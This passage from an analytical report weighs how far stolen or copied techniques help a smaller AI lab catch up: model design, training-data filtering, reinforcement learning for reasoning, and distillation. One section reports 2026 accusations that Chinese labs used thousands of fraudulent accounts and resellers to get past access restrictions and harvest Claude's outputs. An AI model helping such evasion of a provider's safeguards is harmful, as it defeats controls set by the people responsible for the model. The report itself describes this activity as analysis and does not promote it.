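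Dario Amodei took the opposing view in an essay that month. He argued that DeepSeek's gains fitted the established trend of falling costs and that U.S. export controls remained essential, according to McKay's *Anthropic's CEO Defends U.S. Export Controls, Calls DeepSeek's Advances "Expected"*. He had an interest in the outcome, since Anthropic competes with DeepSeek and he had called for stronger controls a few weeks earlier.

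Whether V3 was on the trend depends on the comparison. Kowatek's *Anthropic's CEO says DeepSeek shows US export rules are working* quotes Amodei as writing that DeepSeek had come close to American models seven to ten months older. *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls* quotes him as putting the training cost of one of them, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at a few tens of millions of dollars, perhaps four to nine times DeepSeek's figure. If techniques improve threefold a year, seven to ten months of progress would explain a cost difference of only 1.9 to 2.5 times. At tenfold a year, Anson Ho's more recent best guess, it would explain a difference of 3.8 to 6.8 times, which roughly fits.

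Compared with Llama, V3 was well ahead of the trend. Even tenfold annual progress would amount to a factor of only 2.6 in the five months between the two releases. But Llama was a dense model, which was a weak baseline by then, so the factor of 11 overstates how far DeepSeek had moved beyond what other companies already knew how to do.

Amodei also argued, in a passage that Josephson quotes, that companies typically spend more on training when it becomes more efficient, because a smarter model is worth so much to them. The efficiency gain goes entirely into better models, and only a company's finances limit its spending. A richer company can therefore take a rival's published method and apply it on a larger scale.

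DeepSeek's better techniques made up for its elevenfold disadvantage in compute only while Meta used a dense model. If Meta had then used V3's design with Llama's compute, it would have been about 14 times ahead of DeepSeek in effective compute, according to the formula from Tian and colleagues. Meta could have done this without stealing anything, because DeepSeek had published its methods.

Epoch AI argued more broadly that better techniques raise total spending on compute. It expects V3's main innovations, including latent attention and its method of balancing the experts, to improve far larger models too. They therefore have a strong performance effect and make very large training runs more attractive, whereas distillation mostly has an access effect. Cheaper AI can also take over more work from people and other tools, which increases demand for the chips that run it.

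The article supports this by pointing to the past decade, when spending on AI compute rose more than a thousandfold while training became much more efficient. This shows that efficiency doesn't always reduce spending, but it doesn't show that efficiency caused the increase. As a counterexample, the article notes that spending on computers in general rose to about 1 percent of American GDP by 2000 and then fell, even though computers kept getting cheaper. It concludes that AI will avoid this pattern if it can automate a large share of human work, and that spending would fall if AI stalled at the level of existing chatbots.

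The leaders have not cut back so far. The largest known training run in mid-2026 used about 150 times as much compute as V3.

### A minimum scale within reach

Sanderson and colleagues class mixture of experts as compute-dependent, and think its greatest benefits appear above about 10²³ FLOP. Josephson says more broadly that DeepSeek's most important techniques are compute-dependent, and expects export controls to slow the discovery and testing of such methods. DeepSeek did well with these techniques despite being short of chips.

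But DeepSeek was short of chips only in comparison with the leaders. V3's training run used about 33 times 10²³ FLOP, even though that was only about a tenth of the compute of comparable models. A thief has enough compute to use a technique if its own budget exceeds the technique's minimum scale, even if the leaders have far more. A laboratory with a tenth of the compute of the largest run in mid-2026 could train a model with 15 times V3's compute, so a minimum of 10²³ FLOP would be no obstacle to it.

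The 10²³ FLOP figure is also not a sharp threshold, as Sanderson and colleagues acknowledge. Tian and colleagues measured clear gains at budgets hundreds of times smaller, and their formula gives an almost threefold gain at 10¹⁸ FLOP. A small laboratory is more likely to lack enough chips working together. The smallest unit that DeepSeek used to generate V3's answers had 320 chips, so that each could hold a single expert and keep it busy with requests from many users. A laboratory with few users would have to keep all 671 billion weights in memory while most of the experts sat idle.

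Suppose a laboratory with 64 H800s stole the complete V3 recipe before DeepSeek published it. Its chips would have about 5 terabytes of memory, too little for the 8 terabytes of data that DeepSeek stored during training. Even with enough memory, training would take about five years. The laboratory could still apply the ideas to a smaller model. Ant Group's test model, with 17.5 billion weights, would need only about 210 gigabytes for the same kinds of data, which would fit on three H800s.

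## Better training data: gains that may be largest for small models

The techniques in DeepSeek-V3 change how a model learns from a given text. A developer can also train the model on better text, and some researchers think better data has improved recent models more than new designs have. Small models may benefit most, which would help a rival with few chips.

### From web pages to training text

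A data pipeline turns raw material into the text that a model trains on. Developers usually start with Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. One widely used version holds 240 trillion tokens. Filters then discard pages that are repetitive, badly written or in the wrong language. Next, developers decide how much of the text should be, for example, computer code or encyclopedia articles. Many also generate new text. Nemotron-CC, a public dataset of 6.3 trillion tokens, includes 1.9 trillion that a language model wrote by rephrasing web pages.

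Much of the know-how is knowing which pages are good. The makers of DCLM-Baseline, another public dataset, trained a small classifier to recognise them. By trial and error, they chose two sources of good examples, simple explanations from a Reddit forum and a collection of instructions with answers. An Apple team later tested such choices in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) by ranking web pages by how similar they were to different examples. Models trained on the pages most like the DCLM-Baseline examples averaged 60.2 on ten benchmarks, against 56.0 without this filtering. When the examples came from the code-sharing site GitHub, the average was 52.3.

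So a valuable secret can be as short as the names of two data sources. Leading developers rarely name their sources. Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025), in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, complain that even the reports on Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, whose weights are public, give too little detail about filtering. Some of the missing details are also hard to guess. Removing near-copies of pages across a whole dataset, which seems like good practice, lowered a model's MMLU score from 42.2 to 28.5 in Fang and colleagues' tests. Pages with many copies tended to be better.

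### Seven model recipes and seven datasets

An experiment published in September 2026 compared progress in data with progress in models. The researchers took one public model recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes started with GPT-2 and ended with OLMo 2. The oldest dataset, OpenWebText, has about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users linked to and upvoted. The newest, UltraFineWeb, draws on a far larger crawl and uses a classifier trained to predict which text will improve a model.

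They trained combinations of the two at five budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP. At each budget, they varied model size to find the best split between weights and text. All the runs used the same passage length and method of dividing text into tokens. Losses on different datasets can't be compared fairly, so they scored the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice.

At 10¹⁹ FLOP, replacing the 2019 dataset with the 2025 one gave a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0, and replacing the 2019 model recipe with the 2025 one gave a gain of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, data accounted for about two-thirds of the two gains combined.

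The researchers also trained all 49 combinations of dataset and model recipe at 3.16×10¹⁸ FLOP. Adding a fixed number of points for each dataset and each recipe explained 88 percent of the variance in the scores. A good dataset therefore helped an old recipe roughly as much as a new one, so a rival that stole only one of them could still benefit. But the reductions in compute overlapped considerably. The separate reductions of 12.0 and 3.7 times would multiply to 44, while the measured gain from changing both was 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over six years.

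How datasets rank also depends on the test. The Pile, whose 22 sources include medical papers, patents and legal opinions, did worse than the older OpenWebText. Little of that material helps with everyday questions in English, and a test of coding or legal knowledge might have favored the Pile.

The largest run in the experiment used a fifty-millionth of the compute of the largest known run in mid-2026. The researchers suspect that their data gains would shrink in larger models. What a small model learns from a bad page takes up capacity it needs for something else, whereas a large model has room for both. The researchers also think that new designs helped mainly by making very large runs possible, for example by keeping training stable, and a small experiment can't measure that benefit.

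### Does better data explain most of the progress?

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argued in August 2025 that most of what forecasters call algorithmic progress comes from better data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* takes up his argument to help explain its own estimate that efficiency improves tenfold a year. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, but their designs do not look different enough to explain that gain.

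Millidge's explanation is that developers have replaced raw web text with heavily processed and often machine-written text, aimed at the tasks they want models to do. They have also spent a lot of money on this data, and one supplier, Surge AI, had revenue of more than a billion dollars. Models with similar designs can differ a great deal in ability. Alibaba's Qwen3 is built much like Meta's older Llama 2 and performs far better, but its dataset is larger as well as better targeted, so some of the improvement comes from extra compute. Millidge relies mainly on experience in the field and doesn't measure how much of the improvement is due to data.

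Studies based on loss seem hard to reconcile with such a large share. Gundlach and colleagues accounted for most of the efficiency gains they were trying to explain without counting better data. They estimated from earlier work that data selection improved efficiency at most threefold, but left it out because they considered even that estimate too uncertain.

This objection is weaker than it looks, because loss on a fixed text misses much of what better data does. Training on worked mathematics problems can make a model much better at mathematics without making it better at predicting Wikipedia. Ho and colleagues' estimate of total progress may also include some progress in data, since they could not separate better data from better use of the same data. Better data could therefore account for much of the rise in test scores even if it accounts for little of the fall in loss.

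Epoch AI concludes that both data and scale-dependent techniques matter, but is not convinced that the numbers add up. As evidence for data, it notes that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Techniques that gain value only in larger runs can't easily explain that improvement.

A rival cares more about what its model can do than about its loss, so Millidge's argument suggests that a stolen data recipe would be valuable. But the benefit may be narrow. When the Apple team selected text to resemble ten benchmarks, the resulting model led on those ten but averaged 44.2 on 39 others. A model trained on text selected by the DCLM-Baseline classifier, which was not built around those ten, averaged 46.3 on those 39.

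### When the gain is constant and when it shrinks

The Chinchilla formula shows what to expect if better text simply teaches more per token. Suppose each new token is worth q old ones. A model with P weights, trained on D new tokens, then has

loss = E + A/P^α + B/(qD)^β

The developer uses 6 × P × D operations but gets the result of 6 × P × qD, which is q times as much compute. The gain is a factor of q at every budget, so a laboratory with a tenth of the compute gets the full gain. Subramanyam and Chen (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, add a similar measure of quality to the formula. They tested it on deliberately corrupted text and found that moderate corruption did fairly little harm.

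Filtering differs from this simple case because it reduces the supply of text, which matters more in larger runs, and because q may fall as models get better at learning from bad pages.

*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* provides the most direct test. A Stanford team took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and made five filtered versions. The loosest filter required only a few common English words, such as "the" and "of", and kept 50.4 percent of the text, while the strictest, DCLM-Baseline, kept 2.1 percent. The team trained models of several sizes on each version, repeating the text many times, and measured each model's loss on three other collections.

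At 15 million weights, models trained on text from four of the five filters still did better than one trained on unfiltered text after 100 billion tokens. At 330 million weights or more, training on the unfiltered text eventually gave better results than any filter. Adding pages with their words in random order even improved the 330-million-weight model after about 11 billion tokens of training, perhaps because a shuffled page still shows which words belong together.

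With larger samples, models needed much more training before unfiltered text gave better results than filtered text. A model with a billion weights needed about one pass through the 670-million-token sample, but about ten through a 10-billion-token sample, before it did better than with RefinedWeb, a filter of medium strictness. Extrapolating to all 240 trillion tokens, the team predicts that unfiltered text will overtake RefinedWeb at around 10³⁰ FLOP, 2,000 times the compute of the largest known run. If compute keeps growing fivefold a year, the leaders will reach that level in about 2031, and a rival with a tenth of their compute will reach it seventeen months later. The date is very uncertain because the full archive is 24,000 times larger than the largest sample, but for now both the leaders and the rival have good reason to filter raw web pages.

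How strictly they should filter is another matter. The Apple team trained more than 500 models, and found that the best share of text to keep rose with compute:

share kept (in percent) = 4 × 10⁻⁵ × C^0.25

Under the formula, a developer should keep 4 percent of the text at 10²⁰ FLOP and 22 percent at 10²³. A rival with a tenth of the leader's compute should keep a share 1.8 times smaller than the leader's. Beyond about 4×10²⁵ FLOP, rival and leader alike should keep everything, though the Apple team warns that the curve may take a different shape at such sizes. This result is compatible with the Stanford prediction of 10³⁰ because the Apple team started from text that had already been through some cleaning.

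### How often each laboratory would repeat its text

A strict filter can leave a large training run short of text. At 20 tokens per weight, a leader with 5×10²⁶ FLOP needs about 41 trillion tokens, and a rival with a tenth of that compute needs about 13 trillion. The table shows how many times each would go through three public collections.

| Collection | Tokens | Leader's passes | Rival's passes |
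|---|---|---|---|
| DCLM-Baseline, strictly filtered | 3.8 trillion | 11 | 3.4 |
| RefinedWeb, moderately filtered | 24 trillion | 1.7 | 0.5 |
| Common Crawl, unfiltered | 240 trillion | 0.2 | 0.05 |

By a common rule of thumb, repeated text works almost as well as new text for about four passes. Of the two developers, only the rival could use the strict filter and stay within that limit. But many developers train on far more than 20 tokens per weight, which would take both the rival and the leader well past four passes.

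The limit on repeating text also depends on the training settings. In models with up to 12.6 billion weights, Fang and colleagues found that ten passes over DCLM-Baseline beat a single pass over the ten times larger RefinedWeb dataset, but only after they increased weight decay roughly in proportion to the square root of the number of passes. A thief who took the dataset without that rule would lose some of the benefit. However, *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) predicts that the four-pass rule holds only for models of around 3 billion weights, and that larger ones should repeat their text less. It also finds that text derived from existing text becomes less effective with scale. Both results suggest that a shortage of text will limit the leader's gains before the rival's.

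### Data for a particular purpose

The gain from better training data can last when the training text differs from what the model has to do. In *Advancement or Acceleration?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish data selection that gets a model to the same result sooner from selection that improves the final result. When ordinary training text already matched the target, one method for choosing the mixture of text had a clear early lead, but it vanished by the end of training. When the target was a kind of text missing from the training set, five such methods kept a large advantage. One of them reduced perplexity, another way of expressing loss, by 18 percent in a model with 160 million weights and by 13 percent in one with 1.1 billion.

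The effect was larger still in mathematics. Wang and colleagues selected 3 billion tokens from a 5-billion-token collection of mathematical web text to continue training a small model. Choosing text that resembled sets of worked problems raised the model's average test score from 17.2 to 31.3, while choosing text that resembled the rest of the collection raised it only to 17.5. A rival that wants one capability, possibly a dangerous one, may therefore gain much more from a data recipe than a general benchmark suggests.

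There is also some evidence that larger models benefit more. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) reports that curated data raised the accuracy of models that answer questions about images by 16.7 percentage points at 1 billion weights, 15.6 at 2 billion and 21.2 at 4 billion. But the gain did not rise steadily with size, and the curated data came from Datology, a data curation company. Gains in percentage points also don't translate directly into compute.

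### Taking the recipe or the dataset

A dataset is much harder to steal than an idea because it is so large. At roughly four bytes per token, the 3.8 trillion tokens of DCLM-Baseline take up about 15 terabytes, more than ten times as much as DeepSeek-V3's weights at two bytes each. The classifier that selects the text is far smaller. The Apple team trained its classifier on 10 million documents, less than 0.1 percent of the collection, and used it to rank the rest. A thief could apply a stolen classifier to Common Crawl, which anyone can download.

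The classifier may be more useful than the leader's finished dataset. The leader's cutoff for filtering may be too loose for a smaller run, and a rival with the classifier can choose a stricter one.

Processing the text takes little of the rival's computing power. Scoring all 240 trillion tokens with a language model of 302 million weights would take about 1.4×10²³ FLOP, or 0.3 percent of a budget of 5×10²⁵. In the Apple tests, a much simpler classifier worked as well. A laboratory with 10²² FLOP could use the simpler classifier, and would need to score only part of the archive, because it trains on far less text.

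Knowing how a company made its training data is less useful when the data is private. If the company paid specialists to write problems and solutions, a thief who knows this still has to pay other specialists or steal the files, which is one reason the Mercor breach worried AI companies. Training on the outputs of a rival's model is a cheaper way to get similar data.

How much a thief gains also depends on what is already public. The twelvefold gain from 2019 to 2025 came entirely from public datasets, so a competent laboratory has it without stealing anything. The Apple method produced a 4.7-fold gain over text without its filtering, but only a 1.8- to 2.8-fold gain over the best public filters. Nobody outside the leading companies knows how much better their private pipelines are than those public filters.

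If a secret data pipeline doubled the rival's effective compute but multiplied that of the leader, which trains larger models, by only 1.5, copying it would narrow a tenfold gap to 7.5-fold. But most tests of filtering stop below 10²³ FLOP, and a rival with a tenth of the leaders' compute has several hundred times that. The extra benefit for small models would mainly help university groups and start-ups, or larger laboratories that train small models because they are cheap to run.

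## Reasoning models and distillation: copying the method or copying the outputs

Data filtering improves pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. The biggest single improvement of the past few years probably came from the training that follows. In September 2024 OpenAI introduced o1, the first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. A rival can copy such a model by learning the training method or by training its own model on the original's answers. The second approach, called distillation, requires access to the leader's model but no knowledge of its secret techniques.

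### How reinforcement learning on checkable problems works

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem and earns a reward if it succeeds. Training then makes the successful attempt more likely. A program must be able to check the answer, for example by comparing a number with the known solution or by running code, but nobody has to write out the reasoning for the model to imitate.

DeepSeek described its version in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It started with the pretrained version of DeepSeek-V3, and had the model write 16 answers to each problem. Each correct answer earned a reward, as did following the required format. The software then scored each answer against the other 15:

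advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If only one of 16 answers is correct, and format makes no difference, the correct answer has an advantage of about 3.9 and each of the others has about −0.26. An older method trains a second model, usually about as large as the first, to predict the rewards. DeepSeek's method saves memory and compute by omitting this second model.

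If all 16 answers in a group are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing about solving the problem. When training began, V3 averaged 15.6 percent on AIME, a mathematics competition. A model with that chance of solving a given problem gets at least one correct answer in 93 percent of groups. At a success rate of 1 percent, only 15 percent of groups contain a correct answer, and at 0.1 percent only 1.6 percent do. A laboratory with a weak base model therefore spends most of its compute on answers that teach the model nothing. Dwarkesh Patel's June 2026 essay *The data black hole at the center of AI* gives this as one reason why developers need so many worked examples from human experts.

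The method worked very well with V3. Over 10,400 training steps, the model wrote more than five million answers, and its AIME score rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. The answers became much longer, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as common. DeepSeek called this model R1-Zero. Its answers mixed Chinese with English and were hard to read, so DeepSeek added further rounds of training to produce R1.

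### From o1 to R1 in four months

DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, four months after OpenAI announced o1. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that several laboratories produced reasoning models within months, and repeats a word-of-mouth claim that Anthropic did so in about two weeks. Knowing that something is possible makes it much easier to find, so a thief who took OpenAI's method on the day of the announcement would have gained a few months at most, though one who took it during development would have gained more.

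Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about 4×10²⁴ FLOP to train and o1 about 4×10²⁵. The o1 figure is speculative, since it assumes that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and that the later training added little compute. If it is roughly right, DeepSeek matched o1 on several tests with about a tenth of the compute. R1 scored 79.8 percent on AIME against o1's 79.2, and their ratings in programming contests were close. R1 scored only 30.1 against o1's 47.0 on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, where long reasoning doesn't help much if the model never learned the fact.

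Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates that GPT-4o would have needed on the order of ten times as much pretraining compute to match o1 on two mathematics tests and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. This is a large gain for one technique, but it applies to the kinds of problem in those tests. Part of the gain comes from longer answers, which use more compute on every question, so a laboratory with few chips would need the extra compute for as long as it ran the model.

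DeepSeek had already caught up with GPT-4o before adding any reasoning training. The pretrained V3 scored 87.1 on the exam questions in MMLU, against GPT-4o's 87.2. V3's more efficient design and the seven months between the two releases probably explain most of how it caught up. The tenfold gain from reasoning did not make up for DeepSeek's tenfold shortage of compute, because OpenAI's o1 had the gain too. But copying the reasoning method kept DeepSeek level with OpenAI, when it would otherwise have fallen far behind.

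The method was also cheap to use once DeepSeek had a good base model. Training R1-Zero and R1 and preparing the data took 147,000 chip-hours, or about $294,000 at $2 an hour. That is 5 percent of the chip-hours that V3 took, although it excludes earlier experiments. A thief with the method would have needed a good base model far more than a large cluster for the reinforcement learning.

### The same model trained both ways

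DeepSeek tested whether a smaller model could learn to reason in the same way. It took Qwen2.5-32B, a free pretrained model from Alibaba with 32 billion weights, and trained it with reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps on mathematics, programming and science problems. Separately, it trained the same base model on 800,000 examples prepared for R1, without any reinforcement learning. About 600,000 of these were reasoning problems with answers written by an earlier version of R1, and DeepSeek kept only correct answers.

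It also distilled R1 into smaller models. The table gives the percentage of problems solved on AIME, MATH (a broader set of mathematics problems), GPQA and LiveCodeBench (a set of programming problems).

| Model | Training | AIME | MATH | GPQA | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (671 billion weights) | Full method | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |
| Qwen, 32 billion | Reinforcement learning | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
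| Qwen, 32 billion | Distillation | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Qwen, 14 billion | Distillation | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | Distillation | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | Distillation | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |

The second row is about as close as published evidence comes to showing what a rival could do with a completely stolen method but a smaller model. DeepSeek had its own method, code and engineers, and lacked only a larger model. The result was roughly level with QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model that Alibaba had already made at the same size, which scored 50.0 on AIME. So at this size, DeepSeek's whole method did no better than what Alibaba already knew how to do. When DeepSeek applied the same method to the much larger V3, the score was 77.9.

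The 32-billion-weight model scored 25.6 points higher on AIME when distilled from R1 than when trained by reinforcement learning. A distilled model less than half that size also beat the reinforcement-learning model on all four tests.

Distillation also took less compute. Training a model with 32 billion weights on the 800,000 examples, about 4.3 billion tokens, for two or three passes takes about 2×10²¹ FLOP, a two-thousandth of Epoch AI's estimate for R1. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) found that direct reinforcement learning typically takes several times, or even tens of times, as many chips and as much training time as distillation. One reason, which Dwarkesh pointed out in an earlier post, is that in distillation the model learns from every token of an example, whereas in reinforcement learning it first has to hit on a correct answer.

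These comparisons leave out the cost of training the teacher model. DeepSeek could distil R1 only because it had already trained V3 and R1. A rival that distils someone else's model avoids this cost because the model's owner has already paid it.

### Does the method need a large model?

DeepSeek's early experiments suggest that reinforcement learning needs a large model to work well. It did not meaningfully improve scores on the AIME math test in an ordinary model with 7 billion weights or a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion. As their answers grew longer, these models started to repeat themselves. DeepSeek got substantial gains only after moving to models with 32, 230 and 671 billion weights.

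The model's pretraining mattered as well as its size. In another experiment, DeepSeek trained Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba had prepared specifically for mathematics. After about 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, it scored 22.3 percent on AIME, compared with 7.9 percent for Alibaba's own finished version. DeepSeek chose this model because it came out before o1 and so could not have learned from o1's answers. The gain therefore came from reinforcement learning, not hidden distillation. The result also shows that suitable pretraining data can lower the size at which the method starts to work.

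Other teams soon got reinforcement learning to work in small models too. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce R1, lists successes in models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights. Many of them started from models that DeepSeek had already distilled. One team applied reinforcement learning to the distilled 1.5-billion-weight model and beat o1-preview, OpenAI's early version of o1, on AIME. Reinforcement learning needs a model that can already solve some problems, and distillation gave the small model that ability. A laboratory that can't afford a large base model may get much more from a stolen method if it first distils a stronger model into a small one.

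The advantage of distillation over reinforcement learning is also less certain than DeepSeek's experiment suggests. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) compares DeepSeek's result with one from the French company Mistral. DeepSeek's distilled model beat the one trained with reinforcement learning by 13 points on average, 71.55 to 58.45, but Mistral's distilled 24-billion-weight model led by less than two, 60.71 to 58.91.

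*Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found the opposite order, with reinforcement learning ahead of distillation. Using the same Qwen2.5-32B base model as DeepSeek, a newer reinforcement learning recipe called DAPO averaged 93.6 percent on the paper's reasoning tests, while distillation from R1 averaged 91.4. Both scores are too close to the maximum to show much about harder problems. But a third version of the model, trained by reinforcement learning with a different recipe and probably with questions that were too easy, averaged only 85.1. The details of a recipe can clearly make a large difference at this size, so DeepSeek's 47.0 on AIME shows what one early recipe could do with a 32-billion-weight model, and later ones may do better.

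Forethought thinks the gain from this kind of training probably grows strongly with scale, but finds no conclusive evidence. Nobody has measured how the gain changes with compute, as has been done for the Transformer. Measuring it would be difficult because reinforcement learning comes after many choices about data and pretraining that also affect the result. Another difficulty is that reinforcement learning's main value may lie in helping models with unfamiliar problems, and there is no agreed test for that.

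DeepSeek's comparison has a similar weakness. V3 has 37 billion active weights, so training it takes only slightly more compute than training an ordinary 32-billion-weight model on the same amount of text. The two base models also differed in total size, design and data, and the experiment can't separate the effects of these differences from the effect of training compute.

The minimum model size is no longer a serious obstacle for a rival with a tenth of the leaders' compute. A tenth of the compute of the largest known run in mid-2026 is about 12 times what R1 took, so such a rival could use the 2024 method in full. The experiment with the 32-billion-weight model is a better guide to what a university or small company would get, or to what might happen if the leaders found a method that worked only in models too large for the rival to train.

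### The accusations of 2026

Distillation originally meant training a small model to match a larger model's probabilities for every possible next token. Epoch AI's article describes the R1 experiments as this original kind of distillation, but *DeepSeek-R1* describes ordinary training on written examples. A rival can collect written answers from a commercial model through a public interface, but outside users normally can't see the probabilities.

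In February 2026, three American companies reported that Chinese companies were distilling their models on a large scale. OpenAI told a U.S. House committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect its models' outputs and found ways around its access restrictions, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*. Google reported similar attempts on its Gemini models.

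Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gave the most detail. Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, and the three companies reached it through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release.

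The accusations grew over the following months. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* reports that Anthropic accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of carrying out 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. In September, Anthropic named seven Chinese laboratories and attributed 151 million exchanges to a single Alibaba operation, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026). The two Alibaba figures may overlap. The table compares them with the 800,000 examples that DeepSeek used to distil R1.

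| Company accused | Exchanges with Claude | Multiple of DeepSeek's 800,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | 0.2 |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | 4 |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | 16 |
| Alibaba, April to June | 28.8 million | 36 |
| Alibaba, operation named in September | 151 million | 190 |

The comparison is rough because an exchange is not necessarily a useful training example. Still, every campaign was large enough to matter except DeepSeek's, which was much smaller. But some of DeepSeek's requests had a different purpose. They asked Claude to grade answers against a set of criteria, and those grades can serve as rewards for reinforcement learning on problems that a program can't check. Others asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind an answer it had already given.

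In September 2026 three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and the FBI, published an advisory on the Chinese campaigns. It named six companies and described distillation as the core of their AI development strategy, "not merely a supplement". The agencies also accused DeepSeek of using distillation to train V3 and R1.

China's commerce ministry called the claims groundless the next day and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted on them. It described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026). This is partly true. Elon Musk testified in April that his company xAI had "partly" used the outputs of OpenAI's models to train its own, according to the newsletter article *AI's Copyright Boomerang*. Anthropic calls distillation a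 legitimate method but objects to the fraudulent accounts and the use of Claude to build competing models.

*DeepSeek-R1* had already addressed part of the accusation. It states that V3's pretraining used only web pages and e-books, but that some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek says it did not deliberately add such text in the last phase of pretraining. That statement does not cover later stages of training.

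The number of exchanges measures how much effort the companies made, but not how much their models improved. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Toner (2026), who heads a technology and security research centre at Georgetown University and used to sit on OpenAI's board, says distillation is unlikely to be the only or even the main reason Chinese companies keep up. Toner adds that distillation can speed up or replace some stages of training but cannot reproduce a whole model. The public evidence supports this view better than the agencies' claim about the "core" of Chinese strategy, though the agencies may know more than they have published.

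### How much compute distillation saves

Epoch AI's best guess is that distillation makes a laboratory with little computing power several times more efficient, which narrows a tenfold compute gap but doesn't close it. It admits that the evidence is patchy. The R1 experiments suggest a saving of several times on GPQA and of several orders of magnitude on MATH, and these figures are too far apart for either to represent a model's general ability. Olmo 3, an open model, beat the best other open models of its size with a sixth of the training text. Distillation was only one part of its training method, so the sixfold saving is an upper limit on distillation's contribution. OpenAI's "mini" models are probably several times smaller than the models they come from, yet human judges preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56 percent of the time.

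Even a modest gain in efficiency from distillation can narrow the rival's gap with the leader, because the leader has no stronger model to learn from. If distillation makes the rival four times as efficient and does nothing for the leader, a tenfold gap in computing power shrinks to an effective 2.5-fold. A stolen technique that gives the same gain at every scale would leave the gap at tenfold, because the leader uses it too. Training on a stronger model's outputs can also give the rival some of the benefit of techniques that work only at a scale it can't reach, as training on R1's answers did for the small Qwen models.

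Distillation saves much more computing power for narrow purposes than for general ability. The 1.5-billion-weight distilled model scored 28.9 on AIME, a math test, against GPT-4o's 9.3. On GPQA, a science test where guessing would score about 25, it scored 33.8 against GPT-4o's 49.9. Epoch AI would be surprised if a model a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad range of abilities. Distilled models also tend to be worse at recalling facts, so their benchmark scores may overstate their overall ability. A rival that wants one particular skill can tolerate these losses much better than one that wants to compete in every area.

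A leader can also cut off access by banning accounts or by keeping its best models to itself or a few chosen customers. Neither step would affect a training technique the rival had already stolen. Bans have had limited success so far because resellers quickly replace the banned accounts. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, notes that direct campaigns may be fairly simple to stop, but preventing companies from buying other people's conversations with a model is harder. Withholding the model altogether would work better, but the leader would lose the revenue from selling it.

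Distillation does not replace reinforcement learning. Epoch AI expects laboratories with little computing power to need their own training problems and large reinforcement learning runs to build models that reason well across many kinds of task. *DeepSeek-R1* likewise concludes that going further may still require stronger base models and reinforcement learning on a larger scale. Copying outputs mainly helps a rival get closer to the leader, because overtaking it requires abilities that the leader's model lacks.

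Training on a leading model's answers takes little compute, and the leader's chips generate those answers. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have collected about 100 billion tokens from Claude. Training a model the size of V3 on that much text once would take about 2×10²² FLOP, less than 1 percent of the compute used for V3's pretraining. Anthropic argues that distillation strengthens the case for export controls because doing it at scale also takes advanced chips. The training step needs few of them, but export controls can still limit the base model and the later reinforcement learning, which need far more compute.

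### Is data the reason rivals catch up?

In the June essay, Dwarkesh Patel uses distillation to argue that data drives most AI progress. Open models, which anyone can download, were only about four months behind the best closed ones. A rival can copy data through a public interface, but not training settings, small improvements in model design or other tricks. If those tricks drove most of the progress, Patel argues, catching up would be harder than it has been. On this view, a rival would gain little from stealing a leader's training tricks that it couldn't get more easily by asking the leader's model questions.

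The argument has a gap, because a model's outputs also reflect the techniques behind it. R1's answers were good because DeepSeek had used reinforcement learning on a large base model, and the small Qwen models got part of that benefit without using the method. Rivals could therefore catch up through distillation even if new techniques had produced most of the leader's progress. Patel would count this case as data, since the essay treats reinforcement learning as a way of using compute to generate good examples. But then the argument shows only that the results of techniques are easy to copy, not that techniques matter little.

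Techniques also spread without public interfaces, for example when researchers change jobs or companies publish their methods. Other labs worked out how to train reasoning models within months of seeing o1, so one would expect a short lag whether data or techniques mattered more.

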